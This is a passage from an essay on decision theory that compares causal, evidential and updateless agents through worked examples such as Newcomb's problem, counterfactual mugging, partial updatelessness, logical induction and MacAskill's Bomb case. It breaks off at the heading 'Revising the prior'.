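Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this approach extends to predictors that don't literally simulate anyone. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. One-boxing is worth $750,000 by the prior and two-boxing $251,000. We can model the predictor as tossing a coin, filling the opaque box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. There are then 1.5 instances of the agent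 on average, and half an instance is a simulation, so SIA gives the agent a one-third chance of being simulated. For a CDT agent, one-boxing is better by:

(1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $1,000 = $332,667.

Multiplying this by the 1.5 instances gives $499,000, exactly the difference between the two ex ante values. A halfer who follows CDT assigns only a 25% chance to being simulated. She also one-boxes here, but if the predictor's accuracy were between about 50.05% and 50.10%, she would two-box even though one-boxing has the higher ex ante value.

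Cooper and colleagues then allow the other party's behaviour to depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must choose twice and doesn't remember her first choice. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can model this by supposing that, for each choice, Theodora runs three simulations of her, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. Since Theodora chooses twice, there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea should give herself only a one-seventh chance of being real.

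An exact model of this sort exists only when the dependence is a particular kind of polynomial. If the dependence is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it, and their best policies converge on the best policies of the original problem. If it is differentiable, the agent can use beliefs that approximate the dependence near its own policy, as in Taylor's theorem, either with simulations or with a direct rule that Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding. A CDT agent could then follow any ex ante optimal policy, though it could also follow worse ones.

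The method has limits. Cooper and colleagues show that, for some discontinuous problems, no reasonable rule for beliefs about oneself will always make CDT compatible with the best policy. The method also requires the other parties' acts at different times to be independent once those parties' policies are fixed. And the agent may have to assign substantial probability to being part of a prediction, even when it knows of no simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is bound to act as it does. Someone who thinks beliefs should only describe the world will suspect that this rule is appealing because of the choices it produces.

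### Whether the ex ante loss matters

DiGiovanni defends EDT agents that update by SIA or broad SSA. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking the Sunday bet and refusing the waking bet, and she loses nothing. If she can't, then when she wakes she thinks tails more likely, and the waking bet is worth taking by her beliefs. He sees no reason for her to decide as though she still had Sunday's beliefs. He argues that an ex ante loss is irrelevant to an agent that doesn't occupy the ex ante point of view. He compares this to counterfactual mugging, where an agent should commit in advance to paying if it can, but needn't pay if it first meets the problem after the coin has landed.

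This is a consistent position, and no Dutch book can refute it without assuming that an agent's choices at different times should fit together. But it suits Beauty less well than an agent that never had a chance to plan, because she held the ex ante view on Sunday and used it to place a bet. In the coloured-rooms case, she would pay up to 3 on Sunday for someone to stop her taking the opposite bet. Without such help, foresight is useless to her, because declining the grey bet would replace a certain loss of 2 with an average loss of 3.

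The agent with the calculator may never have held a view about X before seeing the display, so the reply fits its case better. But accepting still depends on the agent taking a narrow view of who chooses as it does. Suppose another N copies face the same bet about an unrelated statement Z. The agent hasn't seen their displays, so it values their policy of betting at −$4.505N. If it expects them to choose as it does, accepting is worth $0.88N − $4.505N = −$3.625N, and it declines. A universe large enough to contain N copies betting on X probably contains others betting on Z. But counting more people as choosing alike doesn't solve the problem in general, because in the coloured rooms Beauty accepted because of the link between white and black.

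Another reply is that the double weighting is correct. One of Christiano's readers argues that the number of bettors is a real effect of the agent's choice. If X is true, none of the copies that see "true" can lose, and the EDT agent is right to include this. DiGiovanni also sees no objection to considering both how likely a world is and how many choices the agent determines in it.

We can test this with 100 copies. If X is true, 99 of them bet and win $99 between them. If X is false, one bets and loses $1,000. The two cases are equally likely beforehand, so the average result is ($99 − $1,000) / 2 = −$450.50. If we list every bettor from both cases with their group's total, we get 99 entries of +$99 and one of −$1,000, which average +$88.01. This is the EDT agent's figure of $0.88N. It correctly measures how well a typical bettor's group does, but it counts the winning group's $99 once for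 each of its 99 members. An agent that cares about total money wants to count each group's total only once.

The reader's point about losers is true, but the prior calculation already includes it by counting no losers when X is true. The double weighting is therefore right only if bets are judged by their expected value after the observation, and only if SIA or broad SSA gives the right probabilities. Christiano's readers also noticed that a group of identical learning programs, rewarded for their joint winnings, could learn the same double weighting, because a winning bet would encourage many programs while a losing bet would discourage only the few that had made it.

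DiGiovanni's strongest counterexample targets agents that refuse to update. Ten people enter a room and God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he puts a red jacket on one of them at random. If it lands tails, he puts red jackets on all ten. Everyone with a red jacket is offered a bet. In one version, the bet wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. An EDT agent who cares only about her own money and uses minimal SSA sees her red jacket, still gives heads a 50% chance, and values the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But before the toss, the chance that the coin would land heads and she would get a jacket was only 5%, so the policy of accepting is worth 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25. With SIA, she would give tails a probability of 10/11, value the bet at −$0.45 and decline.

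The example shows that minimal SSA can be worse than updating by SIA. It doesn't count against updatelessness, because an updateless agent who gives herself an equal prior chance of being any of the ten people computes the −$0.25 and declines.

He also objects to choosing a rule for beliefs by the bets it leads to. On that approach, someone who moved from CDT to EDT, or from selfish to impartial values, would have to change her mind about how likely it is that the coin landed tails. This objection counts equally against minimal SSA as a repair for EDT and against the modified beliefs that rescue CDT. An updateless agent avoids it because, as DiGiovanni notes, the rule that shapes its current beliefs doesn't affect what it does. It can therefore say that X is 99% likely and still decline to risk $1,000 for $1.

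One reader objected that agents able to rewrite themselves would become updateless early on, so if updating were correct, hardly any agents would be doing it. DiGiovanni agreed that an agent should make itself updateless, but only relative to its beliefs when it rewrites itself. It would keep what it had already learned about its own place in the world and stop updating only on what it learned later.

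## Partial updatelessness and when it is worse than none

DiGiovanni's agent, which stops updating only after it has rewritten itself, is partially updateless. In some problems such an agent earns less than both a CDT agent and a fully updateless agent, although we might expect it to earn something in between.

### The lattice of positions

An agent that may learn three facts can include or leave out each one when it ranks policies, so it has 2³ = 8 possible positions, six of them partially updateless. In his series *Counterfactuals and Updatelessness*, Martín Soto describes these positions as a lattice, a partial order in which any two positions have a closest position above both and a closest position below both. If one agent includes only the fact p and another includes only q, the closest position that is more updateless than both includes neither fact, and the closest that is less updateless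 than both includes p and q.

Real agents can't choose a position so neatly. An agent could learn endlessly many facts, so it can't decide on each one separately and needs a rule that sorts new facts as they arrive. The rule could be crude, such as leaving out every fact about coins, or it could run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each fact. The agent won't know everything its rule will let in, and finding out may reveal the facts it meant to leave out. Facts also depend on one another, so if p makes r obvious, an agent that includes p can't easily leave out r.

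### A three-way draw

The following case is an illustration, not an example from the literature. A perfect predictor makes a fair draw with three possible results, and the agent's payoff depends on what it would do if the result were A:

| Result | Agent that would pay in A | Agent that would refuse in A |
|---|---|---|
| A: the predictor asks for $1 | Loses $1 | $0 |
| B | Receives $2 | $0 |
| C | Loses $10 | $0 |

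By the prior, which gives each result one third, the two policies are worth:

V(pay in A) = (−$1 + $2 − $10) / 3 = −$3.

V(refuse in A) = $0.

The result is A, so the agent learns two facts, "not B" and "not C". It can take into account either, both or neither when it ranks policies. We assume that the updateless and partially updateless agents treat the predictor's forecast as depending on their policy.

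| Facts included | Branches counted | Calculated value of paying | Choice | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (fully updateless) | A, B, C | −$3.00 | Refuse | $0 |
| Only "not B" | A, C | −$5.50 | Refuse | $0 |
| Only "not C" | A, B | +$0.50 | Pay | −$3 |
| Both (CDT) | A | −$1.00 | Refuse | $0 |

A CDT agent that stopped updating on "not B" would become more updateless, but its payoff would fall from $0 to −$3. If it then stopped updating on "not C", its payoff would return to $0. If it had stopped updating on "not C" first and "not B" second, it would have lost nothing at either step.

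The agent that pays loses because the predictor's penalty in C depends on what the agent would do in A, and the agent's calculation no longer includes C. The agent has no false beliefs, since the result wasn't C, and unlike the EDT agent in the calculator bet, it hasn't counted any evidence twice.

The $3 loss is calculated from the prior, before the draw. Once the result is A, the agent that pays is $1 behind the CDT agent. Judged by beliefs that include only "not C", it is 50 cents ahead, because it maximises expected payoff under those beliefs. This standard would appeal mainly to an agent that learned "not C" first and stopped updating before it learned the rest.

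### The general condition

To compare a policy π with the CDT agent's policy ρ, let d(b) = U(π, b) − U(ρ, b) be the gain from following π instead of ρ in branch b. We add up these gains separately for the branches that the partially updateless agent still counts and for those it has discarded:

G = Σ P(b) × d(b), summed over the branches it still counts.

H = Σ P(b) × d(b), summed over the branches it has discarded.

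The agent prefers π to ρ if G is positive. Conditioning on the facts it includes only divides G by the total probability of the counted branches, so it can't change the sign. But the difference in ex ante value is:

V(π) − V(ρ) = G + H.

The agent therefore does worse than the CDT agent whenever G is positive but smaller than the losses in the discarded branches. In the three-way draw, G is $1/3 and H is −$10/3, so paying is worth $3 less than refusing.

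A CDT agent counts only what its act causes in its own branch, so it overlooks both the $2 that paying would earn in B and the $10 that paying would lose in C. Its choice is right by the prior, but only because the overlooked harm happens to be larger than the gain.

If we raise the prize in B from $2 to $20, paying is worth (−$1 + $20 − $10) / 3 = +$3. The agent that includes only "not C" and the fully updateless agent both pay, and each does $3 better than the CDT agent. The partially updateless agent pays whenever the prize is above $1, but paying has a positive ex ante value only if the prize is above $11, so this agent does worse than the CDT agent for any prize between $1 and $11.

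A partially updateless agent can also miss a gain. Suppose B pays 50 cents and C gives the agent $10 instead of taking it. The agent that includes only "not C" weighs a loss of $1 against a gain of 50 cents, so it refuses to pay. Its ex ante value is $0, the same as the CDT agent's, while the fully updateless agent pays and has an ex ante value of about $3.17.

A discarded branch can matter even if it was unlikely from the start. With the original payoffs, if C has probability c and A and B share the rest equally, the expected value of paying is $0.50 × (1 − c) − $10 × c, which is negative whenever c is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The partially updateless agent pays regardless of c, because it has already ruled out C.

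Discarding a branch does no harm if the agent's utility there doesn't depend on what it would do in the branches it still counts. H is then zero, so the agent's expected utility under the prior is at least as high as the CDT agent's. For example, an agent can safely update on the boiling point of water unless, had the figure been different, somebody would have rewarded or punished the agent for what it would do given the actual figure.

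### Agent simulates predictor

The facts in the three-way draw came from observation, but an agent can also learn facts by calculating. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) discusses "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which extra computing power seems to hurt the agent. The predictor has less computing power than the agent but can still predict the agent's choice by reasoning about the agent's program. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn its forecast.

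Suppose the agent runs the simulation and updates on the result before it ranks its options. It then takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that settled on one-boxing before using the simulation would get $1,000,000.

An agent could be updateless about everything it observes and still lose this $999,000 by updating on its own calculation. But it does no worse than a CDT agent, because the two follow the same policy of taking both boxes and each gets $1,000. The agent in the three-way draw did worse than the CDT agent because it adopted a worse policy.

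The 2015 post also gives a formal version that uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts would yield $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof.

Suppose the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a certain length, while the predictor searches every proof in Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent one-boxes, so it proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and one-boxes. If they swap axioms and search limits, the agent can work out what is in the box but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. It proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 if the box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty. It takes both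 boxes, and the predictor proves that it will.

One commenter suggested that two-boxing might be correct in the second version, because the agent can't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but was still troubled that the agent can prove one-boxing would yield $0 and can't prove it would yield $1,000,000.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Abram Demski calls agent simulates predictor "all-upside", because the agent gains in the situation it is actually in. He calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside", because the gains go to a possible version of the agent that it no longer believes in, and their size depends on the prior. A reader objected that the gains go to other possible versions of the agent in both problems. The reader thought the problems differ because an agent facing an empty box can make its own situation impossible by one-boxing, while an agent asked for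 $100 is in that situation whatever it does. Demski agreed, adding that all-upside choices rule out possibilities in a way that is definitely an improvement, while mixed-upside choices are a gamble.

The three-way draw has branches where the agent gains and branches where it loses, so leaving out a losing branch can make a bad gamble look good. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, one-boxing is better than two-boxing in every case the agent might leave out. An agent that isn't updateless enough can therefore miss the gain from one-boxing, but it can't end up choosing a policy worse than the CDT agent's.

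Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that the agent choose its policy after thinking only briefly. If the agent chooses after a minute and the predictor has an hour, the predictor can reconstruct the agent's reasoning and respond to the resulting policy. The agent can then safely spend a day simulating the predictor, because it has already chosen to one-box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, the agent does best by one-boxing with a probability just above 95%. Its expected payoff is then about $1,000,050, because it also takes the extra $1,000 almost 5% of the time.

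### Updatelessness about logic

An agent is logically updateless if it ranks policies by beliefs that leave out the results of calculations. A standard prior can't provide these beliefs because probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of one. If the trillionth digit of pi is odd, such a prior gives zero probability to its being even. To be updateless about the digit, an agent needs sensible probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved.

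*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the leading account of such probabilities. Its algorithm, a logical inductor, assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves them over time. It works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. It often learns to predict patterns among true and false statements long before it has the resources to check them.

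Scott Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* why this doesn't make an agent updateless. In his example, an agent may take 5 or 10 units of utility. It knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1, while a much more powerful predictor gives each value a 50% chance. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, R, provided the predictor forecasts that it would have taken the 5 had b been 0. The two main policies are worth:

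V(always take 10) = 10.

V(take 5 if b is 0 and 10 if b is 1) = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (10 + R) = 7.5 + 0.5R.

The second policy is better if R is above 5, but an agent that uses a logical inductor learns to take the 10 almost every time. If b is 0, it has no interest in the reward. If b is 1, it can't change what it would have done otherwise. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone who doesn't know the secret may refuse to say so, despite some awkwardness, so that a refusal wouldn't give them away if they did know it. He says poker is all about this.

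An agent with an ordinary prior over b could go back to it and choose the better policy, but a logical inductor has no such prior. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* traces the difficulty to the traders, which do their own calculations and move the prices to match the results. We therefore can't use the inductor to find what probabilities it would have assigned if one calculation had come out differently. Garrabrant tried replacing it with a universal inductor, which isn't given any mathematical facts. His *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that a powerful one predicts the digits of pi anyway. A sequence that follows pi forever has a short description, and one that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it usually doesn't, so the inductor gives the first a much higher probability.

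Benson-Tilsen calls a suitable starting point a thin prior. It would have to let the agent use the results of calculations when it acts and foresee the consequences of its policies. It also must not start ruling out worlds where those results are different as the agent spends longer working out what the prior implies. Otherwise the agent would gradually stop caring about those worlds, and its earlier self would have reason to prevent this. The prior could include some mathematics from the start, but then no counterfactual mugging based on those facts would ever get the agent to pay.

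### How long to think before choosing

Nobody has found a thin prior, so the practical alternative is to choose a policy early and keep calculating afterwards. Demski calls this a dirty trick because it offers no guidance on how early to choose. In a counterfactual mugging based on a mathematical fact, the agent pays as long as it chooses its policy before it can work out the fact. Choosing earlier extends this to facts that are easier to work out, but the agent then chooses with cruder beliefs. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he describes thinking for longer as a kind of updating and points out that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs.

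Demski's earlier post illustrates the problem using a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. An agent that knows nothing about primes might not understand the offer, while one that knows enough shortcuts for testing primes may already know whether the number is prime. He sees no clear line between being too updateless and not being updateless enough.

An agent can do worse by choosing its policy partway through its reasoning than by choosing before it starts or after it finishes. Suppose a mathematical question with three possible answers replaces the three-way draw, and the agent starts by giving each answer a probability of one third. The correct answer is A. A minute's work rules out C, but deciding between A and B takes a day. If the agent chooses its policy at once or after a day, it refuses and gets $0. If it chooses after a minute, it pays, and its policy is worth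 −$3 by its starting probabilities.

An agent may also be unable to tell how hard a question is. One of Demski's readers built a program that pays in a mathematical counterfactual mugging by searching for short proofs, but it pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. The reader argued that an agent too weak to answer the question is also too weak to prove that it is hard. Demski replied that an agent might learn that a question is hard from experience, or from assumptions that cryptographers rely on. The reader accepted that this might work, but Demski pointed out that an agent that chose a policy so early might choose a terrible one.

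By 2019, Demski thought that being updateless was still worthwhile for ordinary observations but didn't seem to make sense for mathematical ones. He was uncomfortable with this conclusion because he doubted that the two could be cleanly separated.

### Logical and evidential versions

Even with a suitable prior, an agent would need to know what depends on its policy. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (Sylvester Kollin, 2022) compares two answers. In the logical version of updatelessness, the agent considers what would follow from its algorithm's output, while in the evidential version it treats that output as evidence. The two versions give the same answer for exact copies of the agent but can give different answers for agents that are only similar.

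Kollin argues that two real agents trying to follow the same ideal theory would approximate it differently and so run different algorithms. Suppose a twin prisoner's dilemma pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that the other player has a probability s of choosing as the agent does, whichever act the agent chooses. An evidential agent compares 2s for cooperating with 3 − 2s for defecting, so it cooperates if s is above 75%. A logical agent gains 1 by cooperating if the other player runs exactly the same algorithm and loses 1 if it doesn't, so it needs to be more than 50% sure that the algorithms are identical. Kollin thinks such confidence is unrealistic because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. One commenter replied that Kollin takes the rules for logical dependence too seriously,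 since agents build models of it for practical use and can draw them differently.

The evidential version has trouble with a problem called Troll Bridge. Agents learn about acts they rarely take by occasionally trying them as an experiment. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but does nothing if it crosses because it expects crossing to be worthwhile. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sketches an argument that an agent that conditions on its acts will learn to stay off the bridge:

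1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. It then gives crossing a low value, so it crosses only as an experiment.
3. If it crosses, the troll therefore blows up the bridge.

So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The agent can follow the argument above, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and it refuses to cross except as an experiment. Choosing a policy earlier only delays this, provided the time allowed for choosing keeps growing. Kollin notes that people usually say the logical version gets the right answer here, though he is unsure what the problem shows.

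The disagreement also affects the three-way draw if the predictor is an excellent psychologist who doesn't run the agent's algorithm. An evidential agent that includes only "not C" still treats the forecast as depending on its policy, so it pays and does $3 worse than a CDT agent. A logical agent that includes the same fact may treat the forecast as fixed. If so, it refuses and avoids the loss. If the prize in B were $20, it would refuse for the same reason and miss a $3 gain.

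## When the more updateless agent does worse than the causal one

Unlike a partially updateless agent, a fully updateless one discards no branches. By the inclusion argument, its ex ante value is at least as high as that of a CDT agent with the same prior, provided that each policy is worth the same whoever follows it. It can still do worse by other standards, because it may lose money in the branch it is actually in, its prior may be wrong, or its commitments may clash with those of other agents.

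### Paying a known cost

In counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent ends up $100 poorer than the CDT agent once the coin has landed tails. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an updateless agent that sees both boxes full takes the $1,000,000 and leaves the $1,000, whereas a CDT agent looking at the same boxes would take $1,001,000.

An updateless agent can even go home with nothing. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if she foresees that the agent will one-box whether that box is full or empty, and that she is right 99% of the time:

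V(always one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

V(one-box if full, two-box if empty) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990.

V(always two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The updateless agent always one-boxes. One time in a hundred it finds the large box empty, still takes only that box, and leaves behind $1,000 that a CDT agent would have taken.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting his victims demands a single payment of $1, and the man will never face a similar situation again. According to Schwarz, a follower of functional decision theory (FDT) refuses to pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. He calls this advice insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose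 not to be.

Whether an updateless agent really refuses depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Let ruin cost $1,000,000, and suppose he approaches exactly those people he expects to pay, misjudging each with probability e:

V(pay) = −$1 × (1 − e).

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × e.

Refusing is better only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. In that case the updateless agent refuses, and the rare victim he misjudges loses a million dollars by not paying one dollar. If the blackmailer is less reliable, the updateless agent pays the dollar like anyone else.

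### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes an agent that must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she predicted the agent would take the right box. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another prediction.

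CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. To find out what an updateless agent does, let D be the amount of money it would consider as bad to lose as burning to death:

V(take the left box even if it holds a bomb) = −D × 10⁻²⁴.

V(take the right box) = −$100.

The first policy has the higher ex ante value if D is below $10²⁶. An updateless agent with a lower D takes the left box and dies, although it can see the bomb and could have saved its life for $100. Its actual outcome is worse than the CDT agent's, and so is its expected value after seeing the bomb.

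FDT agents reach the same verdict through logical dependence, which *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) compares to the link between a calculator and a person who predicts its answer. If the agent's function returned "left", the simulation's function did too, and the predictor would have put nothing in the box.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would bring should take the act with the highest utility. FDT violates this principle. He anticipates the reply that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, and answers that the same argument could be made with a similar principle for near-certainty.

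One reader of MacAskill's critique noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty left box, the agent can adopt the policy of taking the left box when that box is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. The simulation then chooses left, so a bomb appears only if the predictor makes a mistake, and an agent that sees one pays $100 and lives. That policy costs $100 × 10⁻²⁴ on average, so the updateless agent prefers it and acts as a CDT agent would.

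The conflict therefore arises only if the simulation sees a bomb. The same reader thought that in that case the argument succeeds against updatelessness for humans but not for AIs. Humans may care about themselves without caring about their copies, but an AI's designer doesn't need to give it selfish values.

### Judging the act or the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by claiming that its followers achieve more utility. According to MacAskill, they sometimes mean utility over a lifetime, sometimes average utility if the same problem came up repeatedly, and sometimes expected utility at an unspecified time. He thinks they are mostly asking which procedure an agent would do best to follow, while defenders of CDT and EDT are asking which act is right. Chess has a similar distinction between what counts as winning, which is checkmate, and the rules of thumb that help a player win, such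 as not bringing the queen out early.

He adds that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope that her child followed some other theory. No brain could do the calculations of FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment, so the best procedure for a real person is a collection of rough rules.

His own proposal, global CDT, evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their causal effects. It can then be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be someone who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person one is. By the same reasoning, he can admire the disposition to take the left box in Bomb and still condemn the act.

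Demski replied in a comment that a decision problem should always include a well-specified way for agents to end up in it. Bomb does this by giving the predictor's failure rate. We can therefore judge a policy by how it does across everything that might have happened, including the overwhelmingly likely cases in which an agent disposed to take the left box finds it empty. On this view, the agent that burns had a good policy and met a very unlikely bad outcome.

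MacAskill objects that nobody should choose by the prior. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. The prior favours avocado, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the policy with the highest value by the prior is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Demski is right, and this is the same policy as following the light above the boxes. But the reply doesn't help with Bomb, where the policy with the highest value by the prior requires an act that is much worse than the alternative once the agent has seen the bomb.

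Neither side can refute the other without assuming its own standard. Schwarz admits this about the $1 blackmail. He proposes comparing theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and says that selfish CDT agents generally do better by this test. But the test ignores how likely each agent is to face each problem, and in blackmail and transparent Newcomb the better policy improves those odds.

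Schwarz also describes a case where he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the son would probably never have existed, and he values even a miserable existence. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and is happier.

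Among people who exist, those without children do better. But if we also count people who were never born, a policy of having children may do better, because it allows more people to exist. A commenter objected that if every ancestor in a family followed FDT, each generation would make itself miserable in order to exist, and somebody must have started the line for another reason. Schwarz replied that he had meant his cases to allow for exceptions, so the father probably, but not certainly, made the same choice.

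Some of MacAskill's other objections apply only to FDT's use of logical dependence. A predictor might forecast one-boxing because the agent is Scottish and Scots tend to one-box. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT would seem to recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. There may also be no fact about which algorithm a machine is running. If a foreign calculator puts a minus sign wherever ours has none, we could describe it as computing something different or as using the minus sign to mean "positive". An updateless EDT agent avoids these difficulties because it considers only what its policy is evidence for, but it still takes the left box in Bomb.

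### Reading the dispute as one about commitment

Both sides can agree that, before the predictor acts, an agent with a moderate D would do well to commit to taking the left box. This suggests treating updatelessness as a theory of commitment, separate from the question of which act is rational. The agent makes one general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. If it later sees a bomb, it takes the left box to keep that resolution, though it can agree with the CDT agent that the act, considered alone, is terrible. MacAskill comes close to this reading when he writes that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT".

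This reading makes the advice easier to understand, since the agent doesn't have to believe that it can change the past. It also gives advice that global CDT doesn't. Suppose an agent first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. By then, no disposition it might adopt can cause it to gain from heads. An agent that has resolved to act on the commitment that would have been best to make earlier pays anyway.

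But the reading doesn't settle what to do in Bomb. Someone who sees the bomb without having made the resolution has none to keep, and someone who did make it can still take the right box and needs a reason not to. McClennen and Gauthier tried to supply such a reason long before anyone proposed FDT. Their critics replied, much as MacAskill does, that a plan that was good to adopt may be bad to carry out.

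### A wrong prior

Even someone who accepts the ex ante standard can object to an updateless agent's choices if its prior is mistaken. Let h be the agent's prior probability of heads in counterfactual mugging:

V(pay) = h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100.

This is positive whenever h is above 1/101, or just under 1%, so the agent pays even if it thinks heads very unlikely. Suppose its prior is 50% but the true chance of heads is 0.001. By the true odds, its policy is worth:

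0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90.

The CDT agent gets $0, even if it started with the same mistaken prior.

Evidence about the coin can correct this error without making the agent any less updateless. Suppose the agent initially gives equal probability to a fair coin and to one with a 0.001 chance of heads, and sees a record of earlier tosses before the one that matters. If the predictor's reward on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails after the same record, the best policy is to pay whenever the probability of heads given the record is above 1/101. The agent therefore pays after five tails in a row, when that probability is about 1.6%, but refuses after six, when it is about 0.9%.

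This works because the payoff after one record doesn't depend on what the agent would do after another. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers a case where it does. An agent's prior gives a 50% chance each to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is the one an updating agent would follow. Suppose the agent is on Earth and meets the predictor. By its prior, a policy of paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing has an expected gain of half of whatever the lizards offer. If they offer more than $4,950, the agent refuses, however strong its evidence that it lives on Earth.

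In this case the updateless agent just does what a CDT agent would. But lizards with other tastes might reward agents for burning their savings on Earth, and then it would end up poorer than a CDT agent. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior is likely to contain many worlds like these. People who say that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging are assuming that nothing else in its prior interferes.

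### Paying every week for one coin toss

Demski also describes a mugging in which the predictor returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which he predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

The updateless agent pays every time because it evaluates each request using the same prior. Before the coin is flipped, the expected value of its policy over 100 weeks is 100 × $4,950 = $495,000. Its gains and losses would tend to average out if a new coin were flipped each week, but with a single coin it finishes either $1,000,000 ahead or $10,000 behind, and it knows which after the first week. The CDT agent never pays. If the true chance of heads were 0.001, the updateless agent would lose an average of $8,990 over the 100 weeks by paying.

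Demski expects that many people who would willingly pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth, and more so if the payments depended on a digit of pi. But the ex ante calculation gives them no reason to stop, since the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first if utility is proportional to money. Someone who wants to pay at first and stop later must change the beliefs she uses to rank her policies.

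A rule that Demski calls Eventual Learning would make her stop. Under this rule, the beliefs an agent uses to rank policies may lag behind its observations, but they must eventually include every observation. With a lag of ten weeks, the agent pays ten times, loses $1,000 and then refuses. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, the same agent would keep paying, because the beliefs it uses to rank policies would never include the latest toss. The agent would also eventually stop caring about the lizards.

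Under this rule, the agent pays for only ten of the 100 weeks, which has an ex ante value of $49,500, or $445,500 less than paying for all 100. Because the agent is always partially updateless, it can also end up with a worse policy than the CDT agent's, as in the three-way draw. Demski uses the rule, without insisting on it, to show that an updateless agent may fail to learn things it must know to recognise a counterfactual mugging at all.

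Demski imagines an opponent who objects that an updateless agent departs from the locally best act only when it has a good reason, and that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. He replies that a reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good reason. Nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged, either. An agent with a broad prior might see that it will keep making sacrifices for absurd hypotheses, and rewrite itself to stop.

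He also considers letting the hypotheses in the prior bargain over the policy, so that a hypothesis demanding too much, like Lizard World, would get less weight. He calls this idea hand-wavy. One difficulty is that in a single counterfactual mugging the tails branch gets nothing in return for its $100, so it has no reason to bargain unless the deal also covers other problems.

### Revising the prior

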